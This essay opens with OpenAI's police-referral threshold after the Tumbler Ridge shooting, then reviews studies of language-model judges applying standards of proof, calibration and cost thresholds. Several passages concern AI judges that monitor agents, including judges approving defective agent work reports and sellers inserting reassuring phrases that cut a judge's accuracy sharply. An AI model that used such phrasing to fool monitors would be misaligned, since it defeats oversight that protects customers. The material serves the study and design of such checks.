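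In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The Standard. OpenAI later wrote to a Canadian minister that its automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. After human reviewers examined the account, the company banned it but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that a referral to the police required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the federal police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

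OpenAI set a high bar for police referrals because it was concerned that too many could distress young people when officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson that is highly critical of the company. The page also states that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some of them wanted to call the police.

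The ban and the referral depended on different probabilities. Reviewers could be 99% sure that messages broke OpenAI's rules and still think it only 1% likely that the user would attack anyone. A referral may still be right at 1%. Suppose that a mistaken police visit does 1 unit of harm, an attack does 10,000, and a warning enables the police to prevent one attack in ten. Failing to report a future attacker then does 1,000 units of harm on average, so a referral is justified when the probability of an attack is above about 0.1%. If a mistaken visit did 20 units of harm, because some visits end in violence or ruin a reputation, the threshold would still be only about 2%.

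These invented figures support a lower bar than "credible and imminent", but they leave out two difficulties. Attacks are so rare that no company can easily test whether accounts scored at 0.1% carry that risk. And if the company reported everyone above such a threshold, nearly all the reports could be about people who would never have hurt anyone, and officers might miss the report about a real attacker. The threshold has to be high enough that the police can properly investigate the reports they receive.

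The requirement that a risk be imminent is separate from how probable the risk is. When a danger is distant, investigators can often wait and learn more. But once a company bans an account, it stops seeing what the owner types, so waiting brings no further evidence unless the company recognizes the person under a new account.

According to the trade site AI CERTs, OpenAI promised after the attack to make its criteria more flexible on imminence, set up a direct line to the Canadian police, bring mental-health experts into reviews and get better at linking accounts. Ann O'Leary wrote for the company that it would refer the June account under the new rules. The company made that judgment knowing the outcome, and it is harder to say how many harmless people's accounts would also meet the new criteria.

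British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*), arguing that the company should have warned the police. No court has yet tested the claims or applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If the province wins, missed warnings will become more expensive for AI companies, which will have a reason to report more people on weaker evidence. Unless people can also hold a company responsible for wrongly reporting them, missed warnings will cost it more than wrong reports.

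OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company also announced that ChatGPT will share less information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It is working on applying the same limits to users it predicts are under 18, even without such signs. A more cautious answer does little harm to an innocent user, so it needs much less evidence than a call to the police. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals. To judge its new threshold, the public would need to know how many involved a real danger and how many accounts its reviewers considered but did not report.

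## Whether language-model judges can apply a stated standard

OpenAI's reviewers look for a "credible and imminent" risk, and platforms in the UK look for "reasonable grounds to infer" an offense. A marketplace could similarly tell its language-model judge to flag a listing only if the evidence of a violation is clear and convincing. It could also ask the judge only for a probability and use ordinary code to compare that probability with a threshold.

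Under the verbal design, the model both weighs the evidence and applies the threshold. The designer has to assume that the model can tell how sure it is, and that it reads the phrase roughly as the designer does. A decision-maker has to assess its own certainty before it can apply a burden of proof, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls language models "notoriously poor" at this.

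Under the scoring design, the code always applies the threshold correctly, so only the score can be wrong. The designer has to assume that the scores are calibrated or that somebody can correct them. Most experiments test an intermediate design, in which the prompt gives the model numbers for how serious each of the two errors is, and the model still makes the decision.

### Small models that contradict themselves

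In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses, and the model has to estimate how likely the student is to drop out. Each model answered each question five times from the evidence alone, and the researchers averaged the answers.

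In a new conversation, the model read about the same student and had to choose whether to offer academic support. If unnecessary support cost 100 and a preventable dropout cost 1,000, the model should offer support whenever the probability of dropout was above about 0.09. The prompt gave the costs but not the threshold. Five pairs of costs produced thresholds from 0.09 to 0.91, and eight framings presented them as, for example, an insurance policy, a bet or a ratio. The model reported a probability and an action together. With two repetitions, this came to 16,000 prompts for each style of answer.

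The consequences of an error are not evidence of whether a student will drop out, so the probability should have stayed the same. But when the models gave short answers, it changed by 0.16 to 0.24 on average, after allowing for random variation between runs. A change of that size could raise the probability for the herbal tea listing from 0.8 to above a threshold of 0.91, even if the listing stayed the same.

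In short answers, a quarter to a half of each model's decisions also contradicted the probabilities it had just stated, and the larger models were hardly better. Writing out the reasoning first cut the error rate to 5–8% for three of the larger models, but it was still 15–50% for the others.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples that each paired a model's own original probability with the action that followed from that probability and the costs. This taught the models to act consistently with their predictions but not to predict more accurately, so a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong about the student.

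| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in probability when costs appear (short answers) | 0.16–0.24 | 0.02–0.12 |
| Decisions that contradict the stated probability (short answers) | about 25–50% | 16–43% on unfamiliar kinds of framing, lower on familiar ones |
| The same, with written reasoning (three larger models) | 5–8% | under 2% on familiar framings |
| Correctly identifying which cost is missing, if any (short answers) | 11–43% | 85–99.7% |

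The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects but less well to new framings. Three of the models fine-tuned to write out their reasoning did worse on unfamiliar framings than they had before training. A marketplace that fine-tunes a judge on prompts about lost accounts should therefore test it again before using prompts that describe the costs as fines or refunds.

The last row of the table comes from a test in which half of the prompts left out one or both costs. An irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a note that the support takes about 45 minutes, took their place. No threshold exists without both costs, so the model should name the missing cost and make no decision. Before fine-tuning, the models did worse at this than a program that always answers "nothing is missing", which would be right half the time.

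Fine-tuning largely fixed this, but models trained to give short answers on this combined task still misapplied the costs in 12–27% of complete prompts. For five of the six models, the best system used one fine-tuned model to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases. These pairs handled 88–99% of prompts correctly. Under the scoring design, a marketplace doesn't need the model to detect a missing cost, because the threshold is in the code.

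### Larger models given costs or thresholds

Larger models can do much better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the GPT-5, Claude 5 and DeepSeek V4 families, each at three levels of reasoning. The models read 1,248 versions of patient descriptions. In separate queries, they estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care and decided whether to send the patient to hospital. The prompts described a missed emergency as anything from a hundredth to a hundred times as serious as an unnecessary visit. The researchers compared the decisions with the probabilities to work out the relative weight each model had in effect given to the two errors.

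GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed them when they could reason first, but otherwise hardly adjusted to the costs. The Claude models always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the costs were very unequal. Stating a probability threshold in the prompt instead of the costs gave similar results.

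When the prompt gave no costs, the implied costs varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. *RAILS* (2026) reports a similar spread among nine judges that approve or reject AI agents' reports of completed work. The four that never approved a defective report approved at most half of the legitimate work. Every judge that approved more than 70% of legitimate work also approved at least 43% of the defective reports. A marketplace that replaces its judge with a newer model may therefore unintentionally change its standard of proof.

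Even GPT-5.4 closely matched only its own stated probabilities, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. The models were much better at ranking patients. Given one clear emergency and one non-emergency, they assigned the emergency the higher probability about 95–99% of the time. A hospital with a modest set of reviewed cases could therefore look for the cutoff that does the least harm on those cases, even if the probabilities are too high or too low.

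An earlier study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker control. The researchers gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout several medical diagnosis tasks and told them which costs to apply. GPT-5's implied costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. When asked which costs they had used, the models gave answers that explained only 24–60% of their decisions, so a designer can't rely on asking a judge what standard it applies.

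Adding a model's own earlier probability to the prompt made its decisions more consistent. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions that fitted a single set of costs rose from 75% to 100%. But including the probability also made the models less willing to defer a diagnosis, so it changed the standard they applied. A marketplace that already has the probability can avoid this change by applying the threshold in code.

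Keeping only the probability loses some information. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) used statistical models to predict each patient's true condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4. A designer could recover some of the lost information by asking for a verdict in a separate query and using both answers when correcting the scores.

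### Stricter rules and reworded rules

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested the verbal design more directly. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers changed only the policy for the same records. For example, a strict policy might forbid "any violation" and its lenient version only "clear and significant violations".

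Four small judges and a frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, each judged 200 records under both versions of the policy. The lenient version changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly followed the direction of the change in standard.

Switching between the two policies changed 32% of the verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70.5% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2. The policies also differ in how serious a violation must be, so the test does not isolate the effect of how sure a judge must be.

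The researchers also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features, including the burden of proof and the implied threshold. For three of the four small judges, these rewrites changed 3.5–7.6% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek's verdicts, although every exception still applied as before.

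Rewriting the policy changed no more of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts than rerunning an identical prompt, which changed about 6%. Weng and colleagues still rate the model "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases where the policy's meaning had not changed. But those changes may be random variation rather than a response to the wording.

Weng and colleagues conclude that language-model judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". Their figures do not support this for the switch from strict to lenient, which had a far larger effect than any rewrite that kept the meaning. The figures support it better for small changes in meaning, since replacing "must not" with "should avoid" had about the same effect as the rewrites that kept the meaning. A language-model judge might similarly miss the difference between "clear and convincing" and "clear,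 unequivocal and convincing", the wording given to the Texas jury in *Addington*.

Telling a model to be strict can also make its verdicts less accurate. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that fictional AI systems complied with articles of the EU's AI Act. On average, GPT-4o's ratings were almost half a point more favorable than those of legally trained reviewers. Telling it to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced this bias but worsened every other measure of agreement with the reviewers.

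The meaning a model gives to a phrase may also depend on the subject. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models converted phrases such as "unlikely" into numbers much as people do, but the models' prior beliefs about the statement distorted those numbers. "Highly probable" could therefore require different levels of proof for a claim about herbal tea and a claim about a phone charger.

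### The legal phrases themselves

Kagehiro and Stanton gave students the same evidence under "preponderance", "clear and convincing" and "beyond a reasonable doubt", and found that verdicts followed the standards only when the standards were expressed as percentages. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison with a language model, so nobody knows whether models also need percentages.

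Mock trials with models can't show whether the stated standard affects the verdict if they use only one standard. In UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, three chatbots acted as jurors in a robbery case. ChatGPT leaned toward conviction at first, but all three eventually acquitted because the evidence was insufficient. They might have reached the same verdict under the civil standard.

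*PROSE* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, though it varies the evidence instead of the standard. It describes four versions of a criminal case: the full facts, a shorter version that still supports the charge, a version without the decisive facts, and the accusation alone. A model that applies the criminal standard should uphold the charge only in the first two. The second version helps identify models that reject descriptions just because they are short.

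Some related results suggest that models would have difficulty applying a stated standard. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that models trained on court judgments lean toward guilt because the facts in those judgments are a prosecutor's account, written to justify a guilty verdict. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested four leading AI platforms on legal decisions. When the information was insufficient, standard systems that look up relevant documents averaged only 15% accuracy. A system prompted to list missing information before deciding was 89% accurate across all cases, including those with enough information.

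However, listing the evidence is not always enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that ruled for one side when the evidence was mixed, although their instructions allowed a neutral verdict. In most of these cases, the judge had listed the evidence against its verdict in the same exchange. The small models that stated one probability and acted on another made a similar mistake.

A marketplace could run the missing experiment on its own listings by giving the judge a few hundred labeled listings under each phrase and comparing its verdicts with calibrated scores from a separate prompt. If the judge starts flagging listings at a score of 0.6 under "clear and convincing", the phrase is too weak for that judge.

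### Scores on a vague rule

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested language-model judges' scores on rules about as vague as "no listing may mislead". The rules come from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading" and firms to "deliver good outcomes" for ordinary customers. The benchmark, Principle-Bench, has 168 invented scenarios about cryptoasset promotions. The main judge was an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters.

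The judge was right about 96% of the promotions under the "not misleading" rule but only 74% under the "good outcomes" rule. However, its scores under the "good outcomes" rule correctly ranked 98% of the pairs made up of one compliant and one non-compliant promotion. Because the ranking was that accurate and there were about equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant promotions, a different cutoff would have given the right verdict at least 90% of the time. Most of the mistakes under that rule therefore came from the judge's choice of cutoff, which the scoring design does not leave to the judge.

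The raw scores were not usable as probabilities because their calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) was 0.22–0.27. Sarkar then applied Platt scaling, using 20 labeled scenarios to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. On the remaining scenarios, the error fell to 0.04–0.10.

These figures are rough because only about 40 scenarios per rule remained for the test. Sarkar also assigned all the labels without outside reviewers, and the judge was the same model that had written the scenarios. A marketplace will probably need more than 20 labels, particularly for a high threshold, because few of the labeled cases will score near it.

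Calibration also fails when sellers learn which phrases make the judge more likely to approve a promotion. Sarkar added reassuring phrases, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", to promotions that still broke the "good outcomes" rule. The judge's accuracy under that rule fell from 74% to 27%, while under the "not misleading" rule it stayed at 92%. The test used only 28 altered promotions across both rules, but the drop is too large to ignore. A calibration curve fitted to honest listings would give such promotions too low a probability of violation.

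### How overconfidence lowers a threshold

Take the marketplace's 0.91 threshold for closing an account, which assumes a cost ratio of 10. Suppose its judge exaggerates in a regular way, in that the odds it reports are the square of the true odds:

reported p / (1 − reported p) = [true p / (1 − true p)]².

A reported probability of 0.91 means odds of about 10 to 1. The true odds are the square root of 10, or about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 0.76. The marketplace believes it is applying something like the criminal standard, but it is closing accounts on proof that American judges would call clear and convincing.

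| Reported probability | True probability | Cost ratio if used as the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 2:1 |
| 0.91 | 0.76 | 3.2:1 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 4.4:1 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 10:1 |

Suppose 1,000 accounts score 0.95. The marketplace expects to close about 50 honest ones but closes 187. At 10 units each, that is 1,870 units of harm, compared with 813 for leaving all the accounts open. The exaggeration is not extreme, since the gap between the reported and true probabilities at 0.91 is 0.15, which is smaller than the average error Sarkar measured before rescaling.

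Telling the same judge to flag only when it is at least 91% sure would not help. Even if it followed the instruction exactly, it would still flag at a true probability of 0.76, and the marketplace would see only the verdicts. If the judge returned scores instead, the marketplace could find the problem by labeling a sample of cases scored near 0.91, then raise the threshold to 0.99 or rescale the scores. If the costs changed later, it could apply a new threshold to the stored scores without rerunning the judge.

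The scoring design therefore has strong support wherever the marketplace has labeled examples. The prompt should ask for the probability without mentioning penalties or costs, since mentioning them shifted the small models' answers. The marketplace also has to redo the correction for each new rule, model or prompt.

High thresholds remain difficult to apply even then. In the example, true probabilities from 0.81 to 0.91 correspond to a narrower range of reported values, from 0.95 to 0.99. If the judge answers only in steps of 0.05, it can't report a value between 0.95 and 1, so no cutoff corresponds to a true probability of 0.91. Averaging several runs may produce values in between. If it doesn't, the marketplace could send every account with a score of 0.95 to a person.

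Prompt wording can still be useful if its effects are measured. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 language-model judges that monitor an educational AI product. Real failures had become so rare that false flags far outnumbered them even at a false-flag rate of 1%. The company softened the judges' prompts to reduce false flags, and checked each change against a set of severe failures that the judges should always catch. This check shows whether a prompt has become too lenient for the worst cases, but not how probable a failure must be before the judge flags an ordinary case.

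The wording of a standard also can't make up for missing evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that showing a judge the source document raised the share of errors it detected by 32 percentage points, while giving it a list of requirements mainly reduced false alarms.
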